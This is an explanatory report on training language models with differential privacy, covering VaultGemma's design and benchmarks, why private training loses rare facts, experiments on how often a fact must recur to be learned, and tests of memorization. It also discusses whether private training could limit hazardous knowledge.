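| 1 million | 1 | 4.6 million | 2,500 | 8,200 | 5.89 |
| 1 million | 4 | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 1 | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 3.73 |
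| 10 million | 4 | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 1 | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 330 million | 94,000 | 880,000 | 1.36 |

In ordinary training, more computation keeps helping even at very large scales, but with differential privacy it eventually stops helping. Only more data or a weaker privacy guarantee, meaning a larger epsilon, can then lower the loss further. Ten times as much data helps about as much as an epsilon 16 times as large. For example, the predicted loss is 2.82 with one million records and an epsilon of 64, almost the same as with 10 million records and an epsilon of 4.

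A developer who gathers more data can therefore use a much stricter epsilon. Like diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus, this helps most when the number of copies of that text stays fixed. If the corpus and the number of documents about the Harrowmere glaze both grow tenfold, the product kε in the group guarantee falls by only about a third.

Training with noise differs from ordinary training even when most of the formal protection is given up. At an epsilon of 1,000, which provides no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of text to weights still followed a pattern closer to the one at an epsilon of 1 than to the one for training without noise.

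For these predictions, McKenna and colleagues trained every model with batches of 1,024 and assumed that a larger batch would have the same effect as less noise. When they checked this assumption, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same noise-batch ratio, and they could not explain why. The results may also depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) found that a private version of the newer optimizer Muon performed best with small batches in language-modelling tests, while a private version of Adam, which McKenna and colleagues used, performed best near the batch size that suits privacy. Still, when VaultGemma's developers applied a refined version of the method to a different kind of model, the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss.

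### How Google trained VaultGemma

VaultGemma has one billion weights in 26 layers, and Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. They consist mostly of English web pages, code and scientific articles, from which the developers had already filtered some unsafe and personal content. The *VaultGemma* technical report gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
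|---|---|
| Epsilon | at most 2 |
| Delta | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips |

The developers chose short sequences so they could use the saved computation for larger batches. Each chip processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times per step. Across all chips, each step had room for 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the average batch, and padding filled the empty places.

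Over the whole run, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data. This is about 53,000 tokens per weight, in the middle of the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. The guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer that Google released with the model, which splits text into tokens. It comes from earlier Gemma models, and its developers built it without differential privacy.

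The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, from 2019. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
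| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google compares VaultGemma's quality to that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is fair on average, but some individual scores are worse. VaultGemma barely beats guessing on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, and on BoolQ it does no better than a program that always answers yes. GPT-2 scores oddly high on ARC-Challenge, above the much newer Gemma 3, so the ARC-Challenge row deserves less weight.

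VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 1B by far the most on TriviaQA, where it answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly. On PIQA it keeps almost nine tenths of Gemma 3's score. Guessing inflates PIQA scores because each question has two options, but VaultGemma's margin above chance is still about two thirds of Gemma 3's. Private training therefore seems to reduce factual recall more than common sense about the physical world. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, however, because the two models' training recipes also differ in other ways.

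Someone worried about hazardous knowledge would want lower factual recall, but the loss covers facts in general. None of the seven benchmarks measures hazardous knowledge. A lower score on WMDP would also be hard to interpret, because a model that does worse on school science would probably do worse on biosecurity questions even if it had lost nothing specific to biosecurity.

Google's download page for VaultGemma, *vaultgemma 1b*, called it the largest and best-performing open language model with private pretraining when it was released in September 2025. No larger one appears to have followed, and Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model in September 2026. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026), Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented VaultGemma as proof that the method works at production scale, then turned to helping companies fine-tune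 models privately on their own data.

### Why most developers only fine-tune privately

Private fine-tuning starts with a model trained in the ordinary way on public text and uses DP-SGD only for a smaller, sensitive dataset. This is much easier than private pretraining because the model has already learned grammar, common facts and how to follow a passage, so the noise interferes only with what the new data adds. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that researchers had privately fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with only modest losses in quality. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a typical application, in which a code-completion model is fine-tuned on private source code so that its suggestions suit a particular user or project.

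The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so everything the model learned in pretraining is part of the starting chance. Suppose the potter's notebook was on the web and the pretrained model already answers 1,184 degrees. A company then fine-tunes the model on customer emails with differential privacy, using an epsilon of 0.1. The model can still give the temperature every time without violating the guarantee, because it learned the temperature before it was trained on the emails.

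In *Position* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini make a broader case against calling such models private. People often put text on the web without meaning it for a language model, so they question whether training on scraped pages should count as protecting privacy. They also doubt that the good results will carry over to sensitive fields. The public web may contain little about such fields, and standard benchmarks might not reveal this. Finally, pretraining has helped most in models too large to run on users' own devices, so users have to send their private data to another company.

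The second of these doubts also applies to hazardous knowledge. If public pretraining has already covered a subject, private fine-tuning seems to reduce performance only slightly, because the model has little left to learn from the protected data. But the guarantee also protects little, since most of the knowledge came from unprotected data. If the subject is absent from the public data, the guarantee protects more, but the model must learn the subject despite the noise added during training.

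Private fine-tuning is therefore a sensible choice when the dangerous material is only in the fine-tuning data, for example in a laboratory's internal records. It doesn't limit what the model learns from hazardous text in the pretraining data, so a developer has to filter that text out beforehand or pretrain privately. A developer could also filter the public data thoroughly for ordinary pretraining, then train privately on sources that are harder to check. The noise would then degrade only the second stage of training, but the privacy guarantee wouldn't cover any hazardous document that the filter missed in the first.

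### Why the cost falls on rare material

Clipping and noise both favour what many examples have in common. In the two-weight example, the notebook lost four fifths of its effect to clipping, while the ordinary sentences lost nothing. Rare material is often hard to predict, and examples that a model predicts badly tend to have long gradients, which clipping shortens. Common material also stands out more from the noise, because when a thousand sentences in a batch push a weight in the same direction, their effects add up while the noise stays the same.

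Over a whole training run, one of VaultGemma's sequences would enter about four of the 100,000 batches, so it could push the model in any one direction by at most about four times the clipping limit. The total noise in that direction over all the steps has a standard deviation of about 194 times the limit. (This ignores changes in the learning rate.) This noise hides the effect of a single sequence, which is the purpose of the method.

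Vitaly Feldman gives a reason why training with differential privacy must reduce accuracy somewhat in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He considers a model that assigns labels to examples. The model has memorized a training example's label if it gives the right label when trained with that example but would be unlikely to do so if trained without it. He argues that real data has a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are individually rare but together make up a large share of the whole. A training set may contain only one example of a given kind. If another case of that kind comes up later, a model can often label it correctly only if it has memorized the first example's label.

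A learning method cannot memorize only the useful examples. *SoK* (2023) explains that during training a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a genuine example of a rare kind. For instance, a single page that gives an odd firing temperature could be a misprint or the only correct record of an unusual glaze. A model that needs near-optimal accuracy has to learn both kinds of example.

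Differential privacy limits this kind of memorization because it bounds the effect that any one example can have on the trained model. Suppose a fifth of all questions concern potteries with one training record each, and that without that record the model would guess correctly one time in ten. An epsilon of 1 limits its accuracy on those questions to 27%. A model trained without privacy could memorize the records and answer them all, so the private model loses at least 14 percentage points of overall accuracy. With an epsilon of 2, the limit is 74% and the minimum loss is five points. The real loss may be much larger, because the guarantee only sets an upper limit on what a method can learn from one record, and DP-SGD usually learns less.

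Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, that models trained with DP-SGD lost much more accuracy on underrepresented groups than on others. A model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and training with DP-SGD widened the gap. They found the same pattern in several tasks, including judging whether a text is positive or negative, and traced it to DP-SGD's clipping and noise.

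*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a theoretical analysis of a small network for classifying images, in which each class has a main feature and some less obvious patterns. The network has to memorize those patterns to classify unusual examples correctly. In their analysis, this memorization builds up step by step, but clipping shrinks each contribution and noise disturbs the result. They prove that the private network makes considerably more errors on long-tailed data than on the whole dataset, and confirm this on two standard image collections. The proof depends on each batch including a fixed share of the dataset, which is far from the 1 in 25,000 of a large language model.

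### Does this hold for language models?

Feldman's argument was about classification, but next-token prediction has a similar structure, with the next token as the label. The argument applies most directly to arbitrary facts. A model can learn that "the kilns" takes a plural verb from millions of other sentences, but no rule predicts a random number. *TRAP* (2026) isolates such facts using invented dossiers about applicants. A small share of the training questions ask for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that is not in the dossier, so the model can answer only by memorizing it. In experiments with small language models, the paper describes the model as first learning what examples share and then, if training continues, what is specific to each. DP-SGD mainly suppresses the second part.

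The argument is weaker as a prediction of how useful a private language model will be, because it assumes that people's questions have the same long tail as the training data. Most benchmark questions, and perhaps most users' questions, are about things that many documents mention. A user can also supply a rare document in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorized it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) says it is the first work to test Feldman's theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites a related proof that near-optimal learning requires memorizing kinds of case that occur only once, but says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

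VaultGemma's scores fit the theory, with the heaviest loss in recalled facts, but they are averages over whole benchmarks. A proper test would have to separate facts by how often the training data mentions them. The evidence for uneven accuracy loss is a little more direct, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a language model as well as classifiers. Their model, which predicted the next word in Reddit posts, was tiny compared with VaultGemma. The mechanism should also apply to larger models, since DP-SGD treats a rare sentence in a language model the same way as a rare face in an image classifier. It is harder to say how large the effect is in a model with a billion weights.

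This uneven loss is a fairness problem, but it is partly the aim when limiting hazardous knowledge, because a dangerous detail that appears in one document is also rare. However, DP-SGD equally limits what the model learns about a rare disease, a language with few speakers or the history of a small town.

The loss may also extend beyond individual facts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model that has memorized rare examples can combine them to handle cases it has never encountered. If that holds for language models, private training would weaken a model's ability to combine rare pieces of information, whether the user is a potter reviving a lost glaze or someone planning harm.

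## How often a fact must recur before a privately trained model learns it

Benchmark averages suggest that private training keeps a model from learning many rare facts, but they don't show how rare a fact must be for this to happen. Two experiments from 2026 measured this by training models on facts they could not already know and counting the records that stated each one. In both, privately trained models failed to learn facts stated in dozens or hundreds of records, far more than the formal guarantee can usefully cover.

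### Thirty invented facts

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sentences with invented names, such as "the capital of Zephyria is Mordath". Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in the training set, with five facts at each frequency, and they went through the set 15 times. They trained one version from the ordinary pretrained weights, to imitate fine-tuning, and another from random weights, to imitate pretraining.

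They trained the two versions both without noise and with noise at epsilons of 1,311, 108, 30, 13 and 6. After each pass, they gave the model the start of each sentence and recorded the probability it assigned to the right last word. They counted a frequency as high enough if this probability averaged at least 0.5 over the five facts at that frequency.

Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass through the training data. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At epsilons of 13 and 6, it learned none, although by the end of training it had processed the most common facts about 900 times each. The network that started from random weights needed 30 copies of a fact per pass to learn it at an epsilon of 1,311, and it learned nothing at any lower epsilon.

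The paper gives two thresholds for the pretrained model at an epsilon of 1,311, first 30 copies and later seven. Seven is probably correct, because it appears in a direct comparison with the 30 copies that the other network needed, and a figure caption in the appendix also describes the pretrained model as learning at lower frequencies. The noise at this epsilon is far too weak to provide meaningful privacy, but it still raised the number of copies needed from one to several.

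These thresholds are specific to a very small experiment. Five facts at each of the six frequencies make only 580 sentences, so a fact with 60 copies made up about a tenth of the training set. Batches averaged 64 sentences, which leaves a lot of noise in each average gradient. The 0.5 cut-off also hides partial learning. A model that gives the right capital 40% of the time counts as not knowing it, but someone who asked ten times would probably see the answer more than once.

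### Two hundred records about each creature

In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test to find out whether private synthetic text can pass on new knowledge. To make such text, a developer privately fine-tunes a language model on sensitive documents and has it write new documents in the same style. Other people can then train models on these without access to the originals.

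One part of the benchmark, Geminon, describes 600 fictional creatures modelled on Pokémon. Its training text is about 200,000 short articles, and the main questions are about facts that each appear in about 200 of them, such as that a creature called Boreling is an ice type. The other part uses news articles published after the models' training data ends. One question is who refereed a cricket match between India and Pakistan in September 2025, and the answer appears in at least 648 of the articles.

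The researchers used Gemma 3 models with one and four billion weights. The same model wrote the synthetic text and then trained on it, starting again from its original weights, so any new knowledge came from the documents and not from a more capable writer. The table shows the larger model's percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Geminon, about 200 records per fact | News, at least 200 articles per fact |
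|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Original text | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic text, no privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic text, epsilon 100 | 3.8 | 25.9 |
| Synthetic text, epsilon 10 | 2.9 | 19.6 |
| Original text, trained privately, epsilon 100 | 4.3 | 27.5 |
| Original text, trained privately, epsilon 10 | 2.5 | 21.3 |

The figures above come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives higher Geminon scores for private synthetic text, 13.7% at an epsilon of 100 and 3.9% at an epsilon of 10, but in the detailed results 13.7% is the score of a different pair of models under looser marking. A co-author's web page, also titled *ContinuousBench* (2026), gives about 4% at an epsilon of 100, which supports the lower figure in the detailed results. The main text and the detailed results also disagree about the news scores. On either set of figures, nearly all the knowledge about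 Geminon that ordinary training provides is missing.

The last two rows show where the facts were lost. Synthetic text could fail to convey them because the private model never learned them, or because it learned them but left them out of its writing. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues privately fine-tuned a model directly on the original articles, without synthetic text. This model did hardly better, so most of the loss occurs during private training.

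The private models learned what Geminon articles look like but almost never reproduced exact numbers and names. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely one body of text resembles another, the larger model's text scored 0.83 when it was trained without privacy and 0.73 when it was trained at an epsilon of 10. Two halves of the original articles scored 0.87 against each other. The private models also learned some of the creatures' classifications, which Liu and colleagues attribute to surface patterns. Boreling, for instance, is an ice type and is classified as the Frost Geminon. Similarly, a model trained privately on pottery manuals might write a convincing firing schedule with the wrong temperatures.

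### Facts that appear only once

The benchmark also includes Geminon facts that appear in just one article, which a private model should not learn. The larger model did not learn them from private synthetic text, answering 0.8% of these questions correctly after that training and 0.9% with no training. But ordinary training on the original articles raised its score only to 5.0%, so there was little knowledge for private training to suppress.

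The number of exposures probably explains this. Ordinary training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 articles each, which is fewer than two passes through the data. When trained without noise, GPT-2 did learn facts that appeared only once in its data, but it made 15 passes. A model can therefore fail to learn a rare fact because training was short, so a low score on such facts is not by itself evidence that differential privacy worked.

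### The threshold in news articles

News stories vary naturally in how many articles cover them, so the second part of the benchmark shows how learning changes with repetition. The researchers counted an article as supporting an answer only if reading it let a language model correctly answer a question it otherwise could not. They checked only the articles that a search had retrieved, so the true counts may be higher.

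They report scores for questions with at least 200, 400, 600 and 800 supporting articles. The table shows the larger model's scores in separate bands, calculated by subtracting these overlapping groups from one another. Scores are again percentages of correct answers.

| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | Private synthetic text, epsilon 10 | Private synthetic text, epsilon 100 | Original text |
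|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 855 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 43.0 |
| 200 to 399 | 294 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 58.5 |
| 400 to 599 | 133 | 12.8 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 75.9 |
| 600 to 799 | 79 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 36.7 | 92.4 |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7 | 40.7 | 63.0 | 88.9 |

Below 400 articles, the private models did barely better than the untrained one, in line with the Geminon result. Liu and colleagues estimate that private synthetic text starts to help at roughly 600 articles. In these bands, the gain seems to begin a little earlier at an epsilon of 100, while at an epsilon of 10 it is large only above 800 articles. The highest bands contain few questions, so their figures are rough.

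The change is gradual and, as with the Hubble models, depends on model size. When trained directly on the original articles at an epsilon of 100, the model with four billion weights answered 47% of the questions that had at least 600 supporting articles, and the model with one billion weights answered 38%.

### Why the models learned so much less than the bound allows

The formal bound stops being useful well before a fact recurs often enough for a model to learn it. Without training, the larger model answers about 1% of Geminon questions correctly. At an epsilon of 10, a single supporting record may multiply that chance by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the bound sets no limit even for one record. At VaultGemma's stricter epsilon of 2, the bound sets no limit on a fact with a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 once there are four copies. Yet models trained at an epsilon of 10 learned almost none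 of the facts that each appeared in 200 records.

This is consistent with the bound, which has to hold against an observer who has the weights and knows every other training record and exactly how the fact would change the network. Someone who asks the model a question learns only what appears in its answer.

In the GPT-2 experiment, at an epsilon of 13, the noise multiplier was 0.7 and training took about 136 steps. Over those steps, the noise in any one direction adds up to a standard deviation of about eight times the clipping limit. The 60 copies of a fact, each used about 15 times, could together push the weights in one direction by as much as 900 times the limit. An observer who knew that direction could probably detect the push easily.

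However, DP-SGD adds noise in every direction. In a network with 100 million weights, the accumulated noise would be about 80,000 times the clipping limit, far larger than any change the fact causes in the weights. The network needs all its layers to work together despite that noise to state the fact. These figures ignore the optimizer, which rescales each update, but they suggest that the weights can contain clear traces of a fact the model cannot state. A model's failure to answer a question about the fact is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

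Clipping may also contribute. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that it weakens the learning of names and numbers more than the learning of style. Measurements that Ramesh and colleagues took during private fine-tuning suggest that clipping does more damage early in training and noise does more later, when the gradients are smaller.

### What VaultGemma learned

If the GPT-2 thresholds applied to all private training, VaultGemma would have learned almost nothing, since its epsilon of 2 is stricter than any in that experiment. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by giving VaultGemma and several non-private models the same article-writing test as GPT-J. The table gives the average percentage of claims that a program judged the real Wikipedia page to support.

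| Subject of the articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI products and related topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Scientific topics with pages created after 2020 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| A random sample of older pages | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is the closest match to VaultGemma in training data, though it has twice as many weights. VaultGemma was less accurate than every non-private Gemma model on all three sets, but its scores were roughly four fifths of theirs. It fell much further behind on TriviaQA. TriviaQA is probably the better guide to how private training affects specific details, because each question has to be answered with a particular fact, whereas a model can write an article using safe, general claims.

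On the scientific topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, whose training data ended before these pages existed. VaultGemma's training data probably included the pages, but any benefit was too small to measure. On AI products, most of which are newer than GPT-2, VaultGemma scored 15 points higher. Some of that gain may come from better general writing, but VaultGemma also answers 11% of TriviaQA's questions, which are hard to guess, so it has clearly learned many facts despite an epsilon of 2.

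Scale probably explains the difference from the small GPT-2 experiment. VaultGemma's very large batches left little noise in the average gradient. Relative to the clipping limit, the noise left after averaging in the GPT-2 experiment was about 1,300 times as large as VaultGemma's at the weakest noise setting, and about 9,000 times as large at an epsilon of 13. Epsilon alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many copies of a fact a model needs, because the number also depends heavily on dataset and batch size. A large private run can learn facts that a small one with a much weaker guarantee cannot.

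### False answers in place of missing facts

When the private models had not learned a fact, they usually output a false statement rather than "I don't know." Ramesh and colleagues studied this mainly in their experiment with GPT-J, where ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims about recent AI products from 33% to 38%. With private fine-tuning, the share was 34% at an epsilon of 16 and 32% at an epsilon of 8. The one-point difference between 32% and the 33% without fine-tuning may be chance.

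When prompted for an article on AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, the model trained at an epsilon of 16 described a first-person shooter with a variety of weapons. The model trained at an epsilon of 8 described a free-to-play shooter. The non-private model was also wrong but came closer, describing software for generating molecular structures.

Graduate students in computer science checked claims from 30 pairs of articles by hand. In pairs where the program had scored both articles at 50% or higher, the students found that the source page supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Their agreement with the program was sometimes poor, but they found the same overall difference.

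To see how noise might produce false statements, the researchers used a simple model that counts how often each word follows another. It trained on invented statements linking a person, a food and a place. Of 25,000 possible combinations, 2,000 were true, and the model trained on a sample of 200. Adding noise to the counts gave some weight to pairs of words that had never occurred together, and the model produced more false combinations as the noise increased. GPT-J behaved similarly on the new articles. Private training spread its predictions over more words and changed which words it ranked highest.

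On text that GPT-J had already learned in its original training, the ranking stayed the same and accuracy did not fall significantly, so private fine-tuning did not remove that knowledge.

A false answer does withhold a dangerous fact. Someone who asks for the Harrowmere temperature may be told 1,040 degrees as fluently as the correct 1,184. The same answer also misleads an honest potter, who may ruin a kiln full of pots. Asking again is not a reliable check, because the private models tended to repeat the same false claims across several articles on one topic. Someone who can easily test each answer would be harder to mislead, since they need only one correct answer among many.

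### What could remove the suppression

Privately trained models have failed to learn well-supported facts in particular training runs, but differential privacy gives no useful guarantee of this when a fact has 200 supporting records. A later private model might learn such a fact in several ways.

More data could help, because it allows larger batches and so less noise. If the new data also repeats the fact, the model gets more chances to learn it. Larger batches might help even with the same data. Liu and colleagues used batches of up to 512 articles, while McKenna and colleagues predict that the best batch for a million records at an epsilon of 4 is about 23,000. Those predictions are for models trained from scratch, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the settings in *ContinuousBench* may be far from the limit of private training. The private runs already took over five times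 as much computation as ordinary ones.

Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned language models to the same epsilon and delta but with different training settings, such as batch size and learning rate. The models differed significantly in how much they memorized. A developer who finds that one private model cannot state a fact therefore can't assume the same of another model with the same published guarantee.

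Better methods would have the same effect, and researchers are looking for them. Liu and colleagues call the gap the central open problem in private synthetic text and plan to release new versions of their benchmark every quarter to speed up progress. The *VaultGemma* technical report offers its formulas for choosing model size, batch size and training length as a roadmap to better private models. However, when Ramesh and colleagues tried a method that moves noise away from the weights that seem most important, it did not make the model noticeably more accurate. They also found errors in the published proof that the method is private.

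Such progress is desirable from a privacy standpoint. Liu and colleagues argue that information in hundreds of independent records is common knowledge within the dataset, and that a method that loses it has failed. In their example, a model trained on clinical notes describing the symptoms and treatment of one condition in thousands of patients should be able to answer basic questions about that condition. But the same improvement would let a privately trained model learn a hazardous procedure that hundreds of documents describe.

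### Harmless knowledge goes too

These experiments suppressed only harmless facts, such as the capitals of invented countries and the name of a cricket referee. DP-SGD works the same way on every subject, so there is no reason to expect it to suppress dangerous facts more than harmless ones that are equally common and equally hard to predict.

Private training can also make a model less fluent. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models on three collections of text at four levels of privacy. They found that private training made the models' writing worse, as measured by its length, grammar and variety of vocabulary. Some of what looks like missing knowledge in a privately trained model may therefore be a general loss of ability.

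When private training retains some facts and not others, the difference depends mostly on how often a fact appears, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. In the news test at an epsilon of 100, the model answered 63% of questions about the most widely reported events and 6% of those about events with fewer than 200 supporting articles. If the Harrowmere glaze were dangerous and a thousand handbooks explained it, a similar model might well learn the temperature but not the safe firing schedule of an obscure pottery.

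### The missing test on hazardous knowledge

No published study appears to have tested a model trained with differential privacy on WMDP or any other proxy for hazardous knowledge. VaultGemma is the obvious candidate because anyone can download it, but the result might be uninformative. Models of its size, one billion weights, probably score little above the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP even when trained without differential privacy, so the score could not fall much.

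A more useful experiment would train two larger models on the same text, one privately and one not, and compare their scores on WMDP and on harmless questions of similar difficulty whose answers are about as common in the training data. If the private model scored lower by the same amount on both, it would know less about everything. The experiment would also need a third, weaker model, trained without privacy until it matched the private one on general tests. Comparing those two models on WMDP would show whether private training removes more hazardous knowledge than building a less capable model does.

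WMDP might also be a less reliable proxy for a private model. Li and colleagues checked it against their withheld biosecurity questions only on ordinary models before and after unlearning. Private training affects rare facts most, so if the withheld questions depend on rarer facts than the public ones do, a private model could keep much of its public score while losing most of the sensitive knowledge. WMDP would then overstate the danger. If the sensitive facts are just as common, the two scores should fall together. Only someone with access to the withheld questions could tell which is true.

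## Testing what a trained model remembers

A privacy guarantee limits what a model can learn from its data, but the limit is often far above what the model has learned. Finding out what it has retained requires testing the finished model. A test can prove that the model retains something, but a test that finds nothing covers only the texts, prompts and number of attempts the tester used.

### Completing known text

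The simplest test gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Testers usually take the most probable token at each step, so each passage gets a single attempt. This can miss text that the model produces only some of the time. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a set of auditing tools, therefore also measures the chance of at least one success in n attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is

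1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage that the model recites one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of coming out at least once in 100 attempts.

In a completion test, the tester needs a copy of the passage to write the prompt and recognize the answer. The tester can therefore confirm that a model memorized a known document, but cannot use the test to find dangerous documents that nobody has identified.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

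In a completion test described in the *VaultGemma* technical report, Google took about a million samples of training text, spread uniformly across its sources, and gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each. No output matched the next 50 tokens, either exactly or with an edit distance of up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorization, though newer models showed less, which the report attributes to changes in architecture and training recipe. Those changes do not explain VaultGemma's result, because it used the older recipe from Gemma 2.

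Diwan and colleagues instead chose passages that a model was likely to have memorized. They took 15,000 from a public benchmark based on the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They report that each 100-token passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, its first half has only one continuation there, and its second half is not a simple repetition. After converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 left. The table shows the percentage that each model completed.

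| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10%, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 18.2 | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | 21.2 | not given |

When the model had to produce 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3% and Gemma 2 2B's to 7.8%.

VaultGemma reproduced about 30% fewer passages than Gemma 2 2B, but private training may not account for the whole difference. Gemma 2 2B was built in a similar way but has twice as many weights, and larger models memorize more. Comparing VaultGemma with Llama 3.2 1B would largely avoid the size difference, but Llama was built differently.

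Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts that paired a common first name with a request for contact details. Two of the outputs matched real people. The researchers do not treat these matches as calibrated evidence of memorization because they could not check whether the details were in Google's training data.

### What a million misses can show

If the model recites a share r of the text it is tested on, the chance that it recites none of a million independent samples is (1 − r) to the power of a million, which falls to 5% when r is about 3 in a million. Google's result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, an average rate below about 3 in a million for text sampled in the same way. A rate of 3 in a million would still amount to about 38,000 of VaultGemma's roughly 12.7 billion training sequences.

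The average also gives almost no information about a small set of heavily repeated passages. VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the passages that Diwan and colleagues chose. If each had five copies in Google's data, there would be 5,500 copies among 12.7 billion sequences, and a random sample of a million sequences would have only about a 35% chance of including at least one. The two results would start to conflict only if the reproduced passages averaged more than about 35 copies each. Even that threshold assumes that Google's 100-token samples landed on the right part of each sequence.

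### Why neither result breaks the guarantee

For a passage that is impossible to guess, the chained group formula limits the chance that VaultGemma recites it to about 4 in 10 million with five copies and 6% with eleven. At thirteen copies, the limit is useless. A rate of 7.6% would be strong evidence against the guarantee if the passages had five copies each in Google's data and no model could guess them. The recited passages must therefore have had many more than five copies, or have been partly predictable.

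Both explanations are plausible. Google's data is far larger than the Pile, and its developers could sample a document up to seven times. Nobody outside Google knows how often each passage occurs in that data. Even the counts for the Pile are in doubt, because *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses 1,000 passages from what appears to be the same benchmark and describes them as occurring only once in the training data.

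At least one of the matches is hard to explain as a guess. VaultGemma was given the first half of a checksum, a string of seemingly random characters that software uses to verify a file, and produced the second half. Other matches may be standard phrases or code that a model could continue without having memorized that particular passage.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out how hard a secret must be to guess before differential privacy can protect it. Suppose that delta is zero and an attacker may submit m answers after sending any number of prompts. The chance of success stays below τ, for any τ up to one half, if the secret has at least

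ε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

bits of randomness. For a secret with equally likely values, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of how many values there are. With an epsilon of 2, one answer and a 1% limit on success, the secret needs 9.5 bits. A random four-digit number has 13.3 bits and passes. The Harrowmere temperature, if it could be any whole number from 1,000 to 1,300 degrees, has only 8.2 and fails. Five copies raise the requirement to 21 bits, which takes a seven-digit number.

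### Completing text that was not in the data

A model can also complete a passage that its training data did not contain. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of the completed passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

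The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. They took a random sample of the passages the models could still complete and found near-copies of every one in the original data. Under the stricter filters, more of the passages the models could still complete were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an open model, and found that many of the passages it could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

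Very rough near-copies can also have this effect. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took a recent text of about 250 tokens and produced up to 2,000 scrambled versions by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original word for word.

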